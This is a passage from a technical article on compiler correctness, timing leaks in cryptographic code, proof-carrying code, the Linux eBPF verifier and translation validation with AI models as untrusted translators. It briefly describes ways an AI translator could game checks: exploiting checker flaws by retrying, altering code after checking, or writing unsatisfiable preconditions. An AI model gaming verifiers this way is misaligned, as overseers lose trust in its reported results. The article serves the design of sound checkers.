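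Many programmers assume a more forgiving language than the C standard defines. Wang and colleagues built STACK, a tool that looks for code an optimiser can remove under the standard but not under rules where, for example, integer overflow wraps round. It found 161 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. Turning off optimisation does not reliably prevent such bugs, because several compilers exploit undefined behaviour even at optimisation level zero.

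A better way to secure fact 1 is to analyse the source. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, also offers Astrée, an analyser that reports every possible run-time error in a C program, along with some false alarms. If it reports none, the program has none. Another way is to use a sound type system, which can rule out memory errors. A third is to use a source language that leaves nothing undefined. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) explains that in Axon, the verified compiler that a coding agent wrote, an out-of-range array access ends the program with an error. Because this outcome is defined, refinement requires the target to stop as well.

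### Operations that exist only in the target

Return addresses exist in machine code, where a call has to store the place at which the caller will resume, but not in C. Since no behaviour of S includes a write to a return address, facts about S cannot establish the policy "never overwrite a return address".

A correct translation may well break this policy. Compilers can emit a sequence called a retpoline, a defence against the Spectre attacks on processors, that overwrites a return address on purpose and then "returns" to the function it wants to call. The program's input and output are exactly as the source requires. If a policy forbids such writes, it needs its own proof obligation about the target:

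for every run of C and every store in it, the address written is not one that holds a return address.

Policies about jump targets or particular registers need the same treatment. Refinement covers array bounds only in part. A processor does not distinguish arrays from other memory, but CompCert models memory as separate blocks in all its languages, including assembly. A target program that accesses memory outside a block therefore goes wrong, and refinement rules this out if the source program has no undefined behavior. But a function's local arrays and its return address can lie in the same block, so the block model alone does not protect the return address.

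Someone also has to translate the policy itself, because "never change the balance without asking for the PIN" has to become a statement about bytes at certain addresses. Patrignani and Garg (2020), in *Robustly Safe Compilation, an Efficient Form of Secure Compilation*, advise against having the compiler do this. The target policy is supposed to be the standard for judging the compiler, but one would have to understand the compiler to know what the policy meant. They also reject the definition "no assertion in the program ever fails", because a compiler could satisfy it by erasing every assertion.

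### Staying safe next to hostile code

Most programs share memory with third-party libraries, which may be hostile. Patrignani and Garg use the example of a function that deducts money from an account and requests a PIN if the amount is above 10 euros. The policy is that the balance never falls by more than 10 euros without such a request. In the source language, other code can only call the function, so the test always runs. A hostile library in machine code can set the amount to 5,000 and jump past the test. The policy can therefore fail even if the compiler translated every line correctly.

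A component is robustly safe for a policy if the whole program obeys the policy no matter what code is linked to the component. A compiler is robustly safe if it turns every robustly safe source component into a robustly safe target component. The definition covers all policies of the relevant kind because a compiler's developers cannot know which ones its users will care about.

To prove this, Patrignani and Garg restate it without policies. In their version, if some target-level attacker can make the compiled component produce a sequence of events, then some source-level attacker can make the source component produce a matching sequence. The proof constructs the source attacker from what the target attacker did, a technique called backtranslation. If the component is linked with no other code, the statement reduces to ordinary refinement.

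Such a compiler must add protection that the source did not need, either by inserting checks in the code or by using hardware that keeps a region of memory private. The definition also limits the attacker, who cannot modify the component's code, disable the protection, or write code that refers directly to the component's sensitive memory. Patrignani and Garg proved the property for three compilers, all for small model languages. For mainstream languages, isolating the untrusted library in a separate process is often more practical, but the proof must then rely on the operating system.

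### Keeping secrets through compilation

Robustly safe compilation preserves safety properties, which concern single runs, so it does not guarantee secrecy, which is defined by comparing runs. Refinement does not guarantee secrecy either, because the usual definition of behaviour leaves out how long a run takes. A compiler can therefore satisfy refinement and still introduce a timing leak, as has happened with cryptographic code.

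ML-KEM, also known as Kyber, is an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. One of its functions turns each bit of a secret message into either 0 or 1,665. On Mozilla's bug tracker, jschanck, in *Add defenses against compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber's poly_frommsg and similar functions*, gives the loop in its original form and as Clang may rewrite it. Slightly simplified, the original is:

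```c
mask  = -((msg >> j) & 1);
coeff = mask & 1665;
```

If the secret bit is 1, `mask` is −1, which is all ones in binary, and `coeff` becomes 1,665. If the bit is 0, both are 0. The processor executes the same instructions either way. Clang's version is:

```c
if ((msg >> j) & 1) coeff = 1665;
else coeff = 0;
```

The results are identical, so this is a correct refinement, but the secret bit now determines which instructions run. In *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, Purnal (2024) found that Clang versions 15 to 18 do this under several common settings. By timing decryptions on his laptop, he recovered a secret key for ML-KEM 512 in about ten minutes. In the discussion that followed, Michael Scott posted another function that Clang compiles without a branch for 64-bit x86 but with one for RISC-V, so testing on one processor may not reveal a leak on another.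 *Breaking Bad* (2024) reports leaks of this kind with every compiler, processor architecture and optimisation level it covers, even in libraries that researchers had formally verified to be free of them.

The property that Clang destroyed is called constant time, although it concerns information flow rather than running time. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) defines it using a leakage trace, which lists every memory address the program reads or writes and every branch decision it makes, but not the values it reads or writes. A deterministic program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same leakage trace.

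Equivalently, there is a function f such that, on every run, the leakage trace k equals f(public inputs). The same f must work for all secrets. If one could choose f after seeing the secret, f could depend on the secret, and every program would pass.

This form leads to a convenient theorem about compilers: for each program, there is a function g, fixed in advance, that turns the source's leakage trace into the target's. If the source leaks f(public inputs), the target leaks g(f(public inputs)), which still depends only on public inputs. No such g exists for Clang's rewrite. The original loop makes the same accesses for both values of the bit, so its leakage trace doesn't determine which branch the new code takes.

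Proving that compilation doesn't leak secrets is harder when the source language leaves choices to the compiler, such as where to place a variable in memory. A compiler that based this choice on a secret would leak the secret through the addresses. Conoly and colleagues prove a theorem that accounts for such choices, using Rocq (formerly Coq), for a compiler from Bedrock2, a C-like language, to RISC-V machine code. The theorem covers only programs that terminate.

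Others have proved related results for larger compilers and more unusual transformations. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, proved that a modified CompCert preserves constant time, and reused much of the existing correctness proof. *Control-flow Flattening Preserves the Constant-Time Policy* (2020) covers a transformation that deliberately makes code hard to read. Processors also execute instructions speculatively, before they know whether the program will need them, and these instructions can leak secrets too. Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation*, proved a stronger theorem that accounts for speculative execution, for a proof-of-concept compiler modelled on Jasmin, a compiler for cryptographic code.

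### Why the AI model needs no theorem

Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model always translates correctly. Fortunately, nobody has to. Leroy distinguishes three ways to obtain a guarantee, where S ≈ C stands for whichever relation one has chosen, such as refinement or safety preservation:

- A verified compiler comes with a proof that, for all S and C, if Comp(S) = OK(C), then S ≈ C. Here OK(C) means that the compiler produced C instead of reporting an error.
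- A validating compiler passes each result to a validator, a checker that compares C with S. The validator is verified if someone has proved that, for all S and C, Validate(S, C) = true implies S ≈ C.
- A certifying compiler returns C together with a certificate, a proof that C satisfies some specification, such as memory safety. Anyone can check the certificate, and it need not mention S.

He then proves a theorem that connects them, and the proof takes one line. Let Comp be an arbitrary compiler and Validate a verified validator. A new compiler, Comp′, runs Comp on a source program S and passes S and the result C to the validator. If the validator returns true, Comp′ outputs C, and otherwise it reports an error. Comp′ is a verified compiler because if it outputs C, then Validate(S, C) = true, and so S ≈ C.

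The proof uses no property of Comp, which may be a language model, a random generator or a program written by an attacker. The proof still holds if a language model gives a different answer each time, because the argument concerns only the particular C that Comp returned. The validator's theorem covers every candidate the validator could accept, including ones that no existing model would produce, so replacing the model with a newer one requires no new proof.

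But the argument depends entirely on the checker. If the checker has a flaw, a model that keeps trying until something passes may find it sooner than ordinary use would. The C code that runs must also be exactly the code that passed, so the model must not be able to alter the file after the check.

A project can use different methods for different passes. If S ≈ I and I ≈ C imply S ≈ C, as they do for refinement, one can chain the passes. CompCert's developers proved most passes directly but used a verified validator for some of the harder optimisations. An AI model could likewise take over a single pass and leave the rest of the compiler unchanged.

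### The compiler that rejects everything

Leroy notes that a compiler that reports an error for every program counts as verified. Output safety, refinement and safety preservation all hold for it, since each applies only when the compiler accepts the program. Robustly safe compilation, as Patrignani and Garg define it, assumes that the compiler always produces output, but a compiler that turns every component into one that halts immediately would still satisfy it.

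A less obvious loophole in refinement is that "every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S" is true if C has no behaviours at all. This can happen on paper when the semantics has no rule for some instruction, even though the real processor would still do something. Leroy's longer paper closes this loophole by also requiring C to have at least one well-defined behaviour.

Leroy regards the question of whether a compiler succeeds on useful programs as a matter of quality, which testing can settle. A totality theorem settles part of it by proof:

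for every well-formed S, there is a C such that Comp(S) = OK(C).

A system that depends on an AI model and a checker cannot easily guarantee totality, because the model may never produce anything the checker accepts. The remedy is to add a plain, verified translator as a fallback. If the checker rejects the model's code, the compiler outputs the plain translation, which is slower but correct. Totality then depends only on the plain translator. Rinard designed Axon on this principle.

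The value of a totality theorem depends on its definition of "well-formed". If that definition excluded loops, the theorem could be true and the compiler almost useless. The theorem also does not guarantee that the model contributes anything, since the fallback could handle every program. Benchmarks are the right way to measure the model's contribution.

### What has to be proved, and by whom

Any theorem about the compiler holds only for the mathematical model of the processor. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* checks the model used by the Axon compiler by running 8,200 random assembly programs both in the model and on the processor itself. Of these programs, 82% exposed a defect, either in the model or in the unverified code that writes the assembly out as text. Five repairs removed all the defects. One of the faulty rules compared negative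 floating-point numbers in the wrong order, and Axon's correctness proofs had relied on it.

Some requirements come from the operating system rather than the processor. Apple's macOS reserves the register `x18` on ARM machines, and an early version of Axon stored program values there. Rinard caught this with a test and notes that a proof could easily have missed it, because a hardware model has no obvious place for an operating system's rules. Linking raises similar problems. For CompCert on PowerPC, AbsInt supplies a separate tool, Valex, that compares the finished executable with the assembly code the proof covers.

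In all, a guarantee of this kind rests on six obligations:

| Obligation | What must hold | Who discharges it |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate semantics | The mathematical definitions match the source language as its programmers use it and the processor as it really behaves | Language and hardware specialists, by review and by testing against real machines |
| Correct policy | The bad states include every operation that matters, in terms of the target, and secrecy requirements if there are any | The people responsible for the system, with security reviewers |
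| Sound checker | For all S and C, acceptance implies the chosen relation or policy | The checker's developers, once, with a proof that a kernel checks |
| Per-program conditions | The source is defined and obeys the policy, if the theorem assumes this; callers meet the starting conditions; the target passes the checker | The source's programmers or an analyser for the source; the callers' developers; the AI model, which supplies code and any certificate, and the checker, which decides |
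| Safe linking and runtime | The assembler, linker, libraries and operating system preserve what the proof assumes, and the checked code is the code that runs | Whoever builds and deploys the system, with validation tools and isolation |
| Non-vacuity | The compiler accepts useful programs, the starting conditions can occur, and the target has at least one behaviour | The compiler's developers, with a totality theorem where possible; users, with tests on real programs |

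## Checking the compiled code by itself

Output safety is the theorem that every accepted program obeys the safety policy. To establish it, a checker needs only the policy and the code that will run, not the source program or the compiler. But compiled code has lost most of the information that would explain why it is safe, such as array lengths. That information can come from a proof or types that accompany the code, from guards inside the code, or from the checker's own analysis.

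### Proof-carrying code

An application may need to run its own machine code inside an operating system's kernel, the privileged core that controls the hardware (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). One bad memory write there can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* that the application supply a proof of safety with the code, and called the combination proof-carrying code.

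The owner of the receiving system first publishes the policy. Necula and Lee defined theirs with an abstract machine that behaves like a DEC Alpha processor, except that it checks every memory access and gets stuck if the access is forbidden. A program is safe if the abstract machine never gets stuck on it. The policy also includes the rules of inference that a proof may use and a precondition, which describes the registers and memory when the system calls the code.

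The next step turns the code into a verification condition, a logical formula that implies the code is safe. A simple procedure computes it from the last instruction back to the first. Write rd(x) for "the program may read address x" and wr(x) for "the program may write to address x". Then the condition that must hold before each instruction is as follows:

- Before an instruction that sets register r to the value e, it is the condition after the instruction, with e in place of r.
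- Before a read from address x, it is rd(x) and the later condition, with the value at x in place of the register that receives it.
- Before a write to address x, it is wr(x) and the later condition, applied to the changed memory.
- Before a branch, it is the condition at the destination if the processor takes the branch, and the condition at the next instruction if it does not.
- Before a return, it is the postcondition, a requirement on the result, or simply "true" if the policy has none.

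The full formula states that, for all values of the registers and memory, the precondition implies the condition before the first instruction.

The producer must find a proof of this formula and attach it to the code. This may take a long time, but it happens only once and not on the receiver's machine. The receiver computes the formula again from the code that arrived and checks that the attached proof proves it. If the receiver used a formula supplied by the producer, a dishonest producer could supply a trivial one and prove that instead. Tampering with the code in transit will usually change the formula, so the attached proof will no longer prove it. If the proof is still valid for the recomputed formula, the altered code is safe too. Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C.

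### Proving a loop safe

Here is a loop that adds up an array of n elements, each eight bytes long:

```
      xor  eax, eax             ; s = 0
      xor  ecx, ecx             ; i = 0
loop: cmp  rcx, rsi             ; compare i with n
      je   done                 ; stop if they are equal
      add  rax, [rdi + 8*rcx]   ; s = s + a[i]
      inc  rcx                  ; i = i + 1
      jmp  loop
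done: ret
```

The register `rdi` holds the array's address a, `rsi` holds n, `rcx` holds i and `rax` holds the running total s. All four are unsigned 64-bit numbers. The precondition is that the array occupies L = 8n bytes, and that rd(a + j) is true for every multiple j of 8 with 0 ≤ j < L.

The backward calculation runs into trouble at a loop. The condition before `loop` depends on the condition after `jmp loop`, which is the condition before `loop` again. To break the circle, the producer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time a run reaches the start of the loop. Here the invariant is i ≤ n, together with the precondition, which stays true because the loop changes neither a nor n. Starting from the invariant at the end of a round, the procedure gives:

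| Instruction | Condition that must hold before it |
|---|---|
| `inc rcx` | i + 1 ≤ n |
| `add rax, [rdi + 8*rcx]` | rd(a + 8i) and i + 1 ≤ n |
| `je done` | if i ≠ n, then rd(a + 8i) and i + 1 ≤ n |

Three obligations remain:

1. Start: the invariant holds when the run first reaches the loop. There i = 0, and 0 ≤ n is true of any unsigned number.
2. Step: if i ≤ n and i ≠ n, then i + 1 ≤ n. This is true of whole numbers, and i + 1 cannot wrap round to zero because i is less than n.
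3. Read: if i ≤ n and i ≠ n, then rd(a + 8i). Here i < n, so 8i < 8n = L, and the precondition makes the address readable.

Together they cover arrays of every length, although the checker never runs the loop.

Suppose an AI model writes `ja done`, which stops only when i is greater than n, the same off-by-one mistake as writing `i <= n` in C. The read obligation becomes "if i ≤ n, then rd(a + 8i)", which fails at i = n because the address a + 8n is just past the end of the array. The step obligation also fails, because the loop goes from i = n to i = n + 1. The model could repair the step by weakening the invariant to i ≤ n + 1, but no invariant can repair the read, because a real run reaches it with i = n. A test could easily miss the mistake, because the sum is still correct if the eight bytes after the array happen to be zero.

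### When 8n wraps to zero

The proof of the read obligation has a gap. It relies on 8i < 8n whenever i < n, which is true of whole numbers, but a 64-bit processor computes 8n modulo 2⁶⁴. If n = 2⁶¹, then 8n = 2⁶⁴, which wraps to 0. A caller that computes the array's size this way reserves no memory, so L = 0 and no address is readable. The loop compares i with n, not L, so its first read, at i = 0, is out of bounds. Although no computer has an array of 2⁶¹ elements, n can have this value if the program reads it from a file that an attacker wrote.

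The precondition therefore needs another clause, n < 2⁶¹, which keeps 8n below 2⁶⁴. Either every caller must prove this bound, or the function can test n once before the loop, which takes much less time than testing every element.

Necula and Lee's rules treat machine addition and ordinary addition as different operations. For instance, a proof may simplify (x + y) − y to x only if it has established that x is a valid 64-bit value. In the experiment described next, their precondition also requires the length of the data to be below 2³².

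### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small routine that inspects incoming network packets and selects the ones an application should receive. Running the filter inside the kernel avoids passing unwanted packets to the application. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in Alpha assembly. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and to write only to the scratch area. The filter also had to leave certain registers alone and jump only forwards. The restriction on jumps also guarantees that the filter finishes.

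| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code, proof and other data | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Once the checker had accepted a filter, the filter ran with no added checks. On a 175 MHz workstation, it was about ten times as fast as the standard filters, which an interpreter executed and checked at every step. After 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic on the researchers' network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as it took to check its proof.

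The filters were also faster than equivalents in Modula-3, a language with built-in memory safety. This was partly because the precondition included the fact that every Ethernet packet has at least 64 bytes, which proofs could then use. Modula-3's types could not express this fact, so its compiler left unnecessary bounds checks in place.

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that Necula and Lee call a toy, and people sometimes had to add a fact about arithmetic to the prover. None of the filters contained a loop, but a separate checksum routine did, and Necula and Lee had to write its loop invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the C version in the operating system, and its proof took 3.6 ms to check. They considered invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs. AI models reduce this obstacle because a model that has just written a loop can also propose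 an invariant for it, and a wrong proposal leads only to a rejection.

Proof size could be another obstacle. In principle a proof can grow exponentially with the length of the program, especially when many conditional branches follow one another without a loop. Adding invariants between the branches helps by splitting the proof into separate pieces.

### Types in place of proofs

For some policies, invariants are easy to find. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that if the policy is type safety, the invariant at a loop is just a list of the types of the registers still in use. A compiler for a safe language already knows these types, so it could produce the proof while it translates the program.

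Typed assembly language, which Greg Morrisett and colleagues introduced in 1998, builds the types into the code. Each label lists the type every register must have when execution arrives there. At `loop`, for example, `rdi` would be a pointer to an array of 64-bit integers, and `rcx` and `rsi` would be integers. The checker goes through each block once and, at every jump, compares the current types with those the destination requires. Accepted code can't turn an integer into a pointer or jump to an address that isn't a label.

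Simple types, however, do not relate i to n. A checker that uses them has to reject the bare read in the array loop, so the compiler must put a bounds test before it. More elaborate types, such as "an integer less than n", can make the test unnecessary, but the checker then has to reason about arithmetic again.

### Guards in place of proofs

Software fault isolation forces each memory access into an allowed region, without checking whether the address is correct. Suppose the region has 2,048 bytes and starts at address 4,096. Before each access, the code keeps only the lowest 11 bits of the address, which gives a number from 0 to 2,047, and adds 4,096. A write to address 7,000 therefore goes to 4,952, inside the region. The checker only has to confirm that these steps come before every access and that no jump can skip them.

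Guards give a coarser guarantee than the packet-filter policy. Necula and Lee compared their proved filters with guarded ones that could read a whole 2,048-byte region, even if the packet in it had only 64 bytes. A guarded program can still overwrite its own data, and a guard can redirect a write without signalling an error. The proved filters ran about 25% faster than the guarded ones. Necula and Lee cite run-time overheads of up to 20% for guarding reads as well as writes, and note that a simple checker must reject code from which an optimiser has removed redundant guards. To accept such code, the checker would have to repeat the optimiser's analysis. The two methods do combine well. Necula and Lee also attached proofs to the guarded filters, and these proofs were about as large and as quick to check as those for the other filters.

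WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers and many servers run, restricts jumps through its type system and memory accesses through guards. A validator checks in one pass that every instruction gets operands of the right type and that each branch leads to the boundary of an enclosing block. Memory is a single array of bytes, and any access outside it stops the program. With 32-bit addresses, the engine can reserve a large enough range of addresses around this array for the processor's memory protection to catch most out-of-bounds accesses with little slowdown. An overflow in one C array can still corrupt another, because both lie in the same WebAssembly memory, but the program can't overwrite return addresses, which are stored outside that memory.

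The validator checks WebAssembly code, which another compiler then translates into machine code. A mistake in that compiler can break the sandbox. In 2022 Jay Bosamiya, Wen Shih Lim and Bryan Parno built two compilers to prevent this. They proved that the first, vWasm, always produces machine code that stays inside the sandbox. The second, rWasm, first translates WebAssembly into safe Rust and relies on the Rust compiler to enforce the sandbox's limits.

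### What the Linux verifier rejects

Linux uses the fourth method, in which the checker does the analysis itself. Users can load small programs into the kernel in a bytecode called eBPF. The kernel's eBPF verifier must first establish that a program accesses memory safely and finishes on every input. A compiler inside the kernel then translates the bytecode into machine code.

The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the range of each value, along with any bits whose values are certain. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that this method rejects. The program writes a record of u bytes to an 800-byte buffer, where u can be anything from 0 to 800. It then writes a second record of at most 800 − u bytes directly after the first. The second write can never pass the end of the buffer, because u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier stores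 only a range of 0 to 800 for both the second record's starting position and its length. Those ranges allow a sum of up to 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

Loops are another weakness. According to *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* (2026), the verifier works through a simple loop one iteration at a time until it reaches the exit, so it can hit its instruction limit unnecessarily. If the limit is one million instructions, a five-instruction loop can reach it after 200,000 iterations. With a loop invariant, a checker would need to examine those five instructions only once.

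The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What accepted code cannot do | Cost while the code runs | Safe programs it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | Break the policy, which can be very detailed | None | Those that arrive without a proof |
| Typed assembly language | Forge a pointer or use a value as the wrong type | Bounds tests that the types do not make redundant | Those that are safe for reasons the types cannot express |
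| Software fault isolation | Access memory outside its region | Up to about 20% if it guards reads too | Those that lack the expected guards, even redundant ones |
| WebAssembly validation | Access memory outside its own, or jump to an arbitrary address | Bounds checks, often with help from the processor | Those with mismatched types or unrestricted jumps |
| Linux eBPF verifier | Access kernel memory without permission, or run forever | Little, since it does most checks in advance | Those that depend on relations between values, and some with long loops |

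The table assumes that each checker is sound and that the policy covers every operation the code can request. eBPF programs can call helper functions in the kernel, and the verifier does not check what these functions do. Williams, Le, Xu and their co-authors argue that helpers are increasingly used to get around the verifier's restrictions, which also bypasses its guarantees.

### Bringing a proof to the kernel

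Proof-carrying code has now returned to the problem it started with. In November 2025 Sun (2025) proposed a change to Linux, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, that lets a program supply a proof where the verifier's own analysis fails. The system is called BCF, short for eBPF Certificate Framework. When the verifier cannot establish a safety condition C on some path, it writes down the formula

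P and not C

where P describes the values for which a run takes that path. If no values satisfy the formula, C always holds there. An SMT solver outside the kernel looks for a proof of this, and a checker inside the kernel tests the proof. If the proof is valid, the verifier continues with the new fact. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, which nobody has to trust, while the checker has about 5,000.

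With BCF, Linux could accept 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and even the largest took less than about three seconds to check. Cai and colleagues show a proof for the 800-byte buffer that has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central step, u + (800 − u) = 800, is the algebra that the verifier lacks.

In his reply to the proposal, Alexei Starovoitov (2025), who helps maintain this part of Linux, wrote that many of the rejected programs in Sun's collection of roughly 1,500 files looked similar. Sun answered that he had already reduced 1,588 files to 512 that caused the verifier to do different work. The variety matters because, if a few patterns account for most rejections, extending the verifier to handle them may be simpler than adding a proof checker to the kernel.

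Other researchers want to rely more on proofs. The toolchain in *VEP* (2025) compiles annotated C into annotated bytecode for a small proof checker. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes certificates that contain the invariants for every loop. The checker would confirm that each invariant holds on entry, still holds after each iteration, and shows that every memory access is safe, which are the three obligations from the array example. Fink and his colleagues have a prototype for a subset of eBPF and expect the greatest gains on large programs. They regard the policy as a central difficulty, since it has to cover every helper function and change whenever the kernel does. An earlier paper, *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers* (Nelson, Wang and Torlak, 2021), used general-purpose proofs in Lean. According to Cai and colleagues, those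 proofs became very large and the project ended.

### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

BCF's proof checker is small, at 5,000 lines, but it still contained serious mistakes. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to formalise it. The checker accepted some steps without checking them, so a proof could include any equation there. These unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all proof steps in one set of real programs.

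Another bug was the same wrap-around mistake. One of the checker's rules simplifies y·a < x·a by cancelling a, which is valid in ordinary algebra if a is positive. But on 8-bit signed numbers, if y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product y·a = 128 is too large and wraps to −128. Then y·a < x·a is true, although y < x is false. The rule therefore lets a proof equate a true statement with a false one, and any statement can be derived from that contradiction. Cai and colleagues used this to build a 13-step certificate that "proves" any safety condition, and a kernel with BCF's checker accepted their forged certificates.

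Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of soundness. They first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula. They then wrote a C version of about 6,600 lines and proved that it accepts nothing the Lean version rejects, never performs an undefined operation, and frees all the memory it uses. They had discovered the wrap-around bug when the proof for that rule failed.

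A checker in a kernel must also withstand certificates designed to overload it. Keel sets a time budget and a memory budget, both proportional to the size of the input. It deducts from them before each operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. Cai and colleagues proved that these budgets limit the total time and memory. Keel is also 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall, and it checks most certificates in 12 to 13 microseconds.

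AI tools, including Claude and Google's Gemini, helped write Keel's code and proofs under the researchers' direction. Lean checked every proof, so nobody had to trust these tools. The guarantee still depends on the verifier producing the correct formula, on the mathematical models of C and of the kernel's functions, on the program that prints the C code, and on the C compiler.

Linux may nonetheless move towards run-time checks instead of proofs. In *BPF in the agentic era*, Alden (2026) reports a talk in which Starovoitov called eBPF the only kind of programming where he had seen AI models give up. He blamed the verifier's error messages, which are long and rarely identify the real problem. He plans for ordinary eBPF programs written in Rust to pass without trouble, with run-time checks where the verifier cannot settle a question in advance. eBPF Foundation material describes a similar system,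 ePass, which repairs rejected programs by inserting checks and then resubmits them to the verifier. In *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, Sun and Su (2025) measured an average slowdown of only 1.2% for their version of run-time enforcement, which also reduced trusted code by a factor of 4.5.

Guards suit AI-written code because the model does not need to work out why its program is safe. Proofs are worth the effort where the extra instructions that guards add would slow the program too much, or where stopping the program would itself be dangerous.

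### Asking the model for the proof

Most programmers don't write formal specifications, and few would start doing so to use an AI assistant. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, suggest proof-carrying code completions, where the user instead picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains `..`". The system attaches matching preconditions to every function that could violate the property, for instance those that open or write files. The model must then write the code and a proof that each call to such a function meets its preconditions. This works as long as the code has no other way to affect the outside world.

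The prototype uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If verification fails, the model receives the error messages and can try again, up to five attempts in all. Because the verifier checks each dangerous call separately, it can check an incomplete function.

In the one task tested, GPT-4 had to append a file name to the folder `/home/user/documents/`. When asked for ordinary Python, it only joined the two strings, so a file name such as `../../../etc/passwd` would lead out of the folder to a sensitive file. When asked for Dafny, its first attempt passed the verifier and cost about 11 cents.

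However, the Dafny version does not test the file name. GPT-4 met the preconditions by giving its own function nearly the same ones, so the caller has to prove that the name contains no dangerous pattern. This is legitimate, and the verifier will reject a caller that ignores the requirement. But in a real program the name may come from a stranger on the internet, so the code has to test it at some point. A model could also pass the verifier by writing preconditions that no caller can meet, which would make the function safe but unusable. Kamran and colleagues checked that this had not happened.

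Another limit of the prototype was that the researchers wrote the preconditions by hand. They also found that language models had much more trouble with Dafny than with mainstream languages. The models have since improved a great deal. GPT-4 needed five examples in its prompt to produce nine lines of Dafny. Two years later, AI tools helped write the two main proofs about Keel's C code, which run to about 65,000 lines of Lean.

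### Safe code that computes the wrong answer

None of the three obligations for the array loop involves the total s. If a model writes `sub` instead of `add`, the function returns the negative of the sum, but the verification condition does not change, so the same certificate is valid for both programs. Similarly, a packet filter that accepts every packet is just as safe for the kernel's memory, but a firewall that relied on it would block nothing.

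A postcondition can rule out such mistakes. For the loop, it would require that on return

s = a[0] + a[1] + … + a[n−1] (modulo 2⁶⁴)

and the invariant would have to include the matching statement about the first i elements. The version with `sub` would then fail the step obligation. But someone has to write a postcondition like this for every function, and for most software nobody has. What usually does exist is a source program, which already defines what the compiled code should compute.

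## Checking each translation against its source program

Translation validation uses the source program as the specification for its translation. After each translation, a checker tries to prove that the target program refines the source program. Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced the method in 1998 for conventional compilers. In *Getting compilers right*, Lopes recommends it for security because a compiler that deletes redundant bounds checks may have a bug that makes it delete one that is needed. Validation would catch the mistake, because the source program stops on an out-of-bounds index while the target program continues.

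With an AI model as the translator, validation becomes a loop:

1. The model receives a function and proposes a replacement.
2. The checker looks for a proof that the replacement refines the original.
3. If it finds a proof, the compiler uses the replacement.
4. If it finds a counterexample, an input on which the replacement does something the original does not allow, the model receives that input and tries again.
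5. If the attempts run out, or the checker reaches no verdict, the compiler keeps the original function.

The loop preserves any faults in the original, since refinement leads to safety only when the source is itself safe.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) uses such a loop to turn single rewrites into general rules for LLVM. Alive2 checks each candidate, and in the first stage its counterexamples go back to the model. A second tool then estimates whether the new code runs more efficiently.

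The checker should not be another language model. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that combined a bounded checker with a language-model judge and had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

### Refinement with poison values

LLVM divides undefined behaviour into two kinds. Immediate undefined behaviour covers operations that make most processors stop, such as dividing by zero or reading through a null pointer. According to LLVM's manual on the subject, if a run reaches such an operation, the compiler need not preserve anything the run did, including output it printed earlier.

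The milder kind of undefined behaviour produces a poison value, which marks a result that the program should not rely on. An addition with the `nsw` flag returns poison if it overflows as a signed number, and so does a shift by too many places. Most instructions return poison if one of their inputs is poison. A program may compute a poison value and ignore it, but branching on poison or dividing by it is immediate undefined behaviour.

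For a function that only returns a value, refinement then means the following for every input:

| If the source … | … then the target |
|---|---|
| triggers immediate undefined behaviour | may do anything |
| returns poison | may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour |
| returns an ordinary value | must return the same value, without immediate undefined behaviour |

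If the functions write to memory, the final contents of memory must satisfy a similar condition. LLVM has a third, older kind of undefined value called undef, which can differ each time the program uses it. LLVM's developers are phasing it out.

Suppose a model adds the `nsw` flag to an 8-bit addition:

```
source:   %r = add i8 %x, 1
target:   %r = add nsw i8 %x, 1
```

Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127. For x = 127, the source wraps around to −128, an ordinary value, but the target returns poison, so the target does not refine the source. Both versions give the same result for the other 255 inputs. Removing the flag is always correct, because −128 is an acceptable replacement for poison.

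Running the program would not normally reveal this mistake, because the processor uses the same instruction for both additions and returns −128 either way. But if the program later tests for overflow with `%r < %x`, another optimisation may now delete the test, as in the `next` function. That deletion is correct given the flag, so a validator has to catch the earlier mistake.

The next rewrite moves a division ahead of its zero test. The source is this C function:

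```c
unsigned quotient(unsigned x, unsigned y) {
    if (y == 0) return 0;
    return x / y;
}
```

The target divides first and chooses afterwards, which avoids a branch:

```
%q = udiv i32 %x, %y
%z = icmp eq i32 %y, 0
%r = select i1 %z, i32 0, i32 %q
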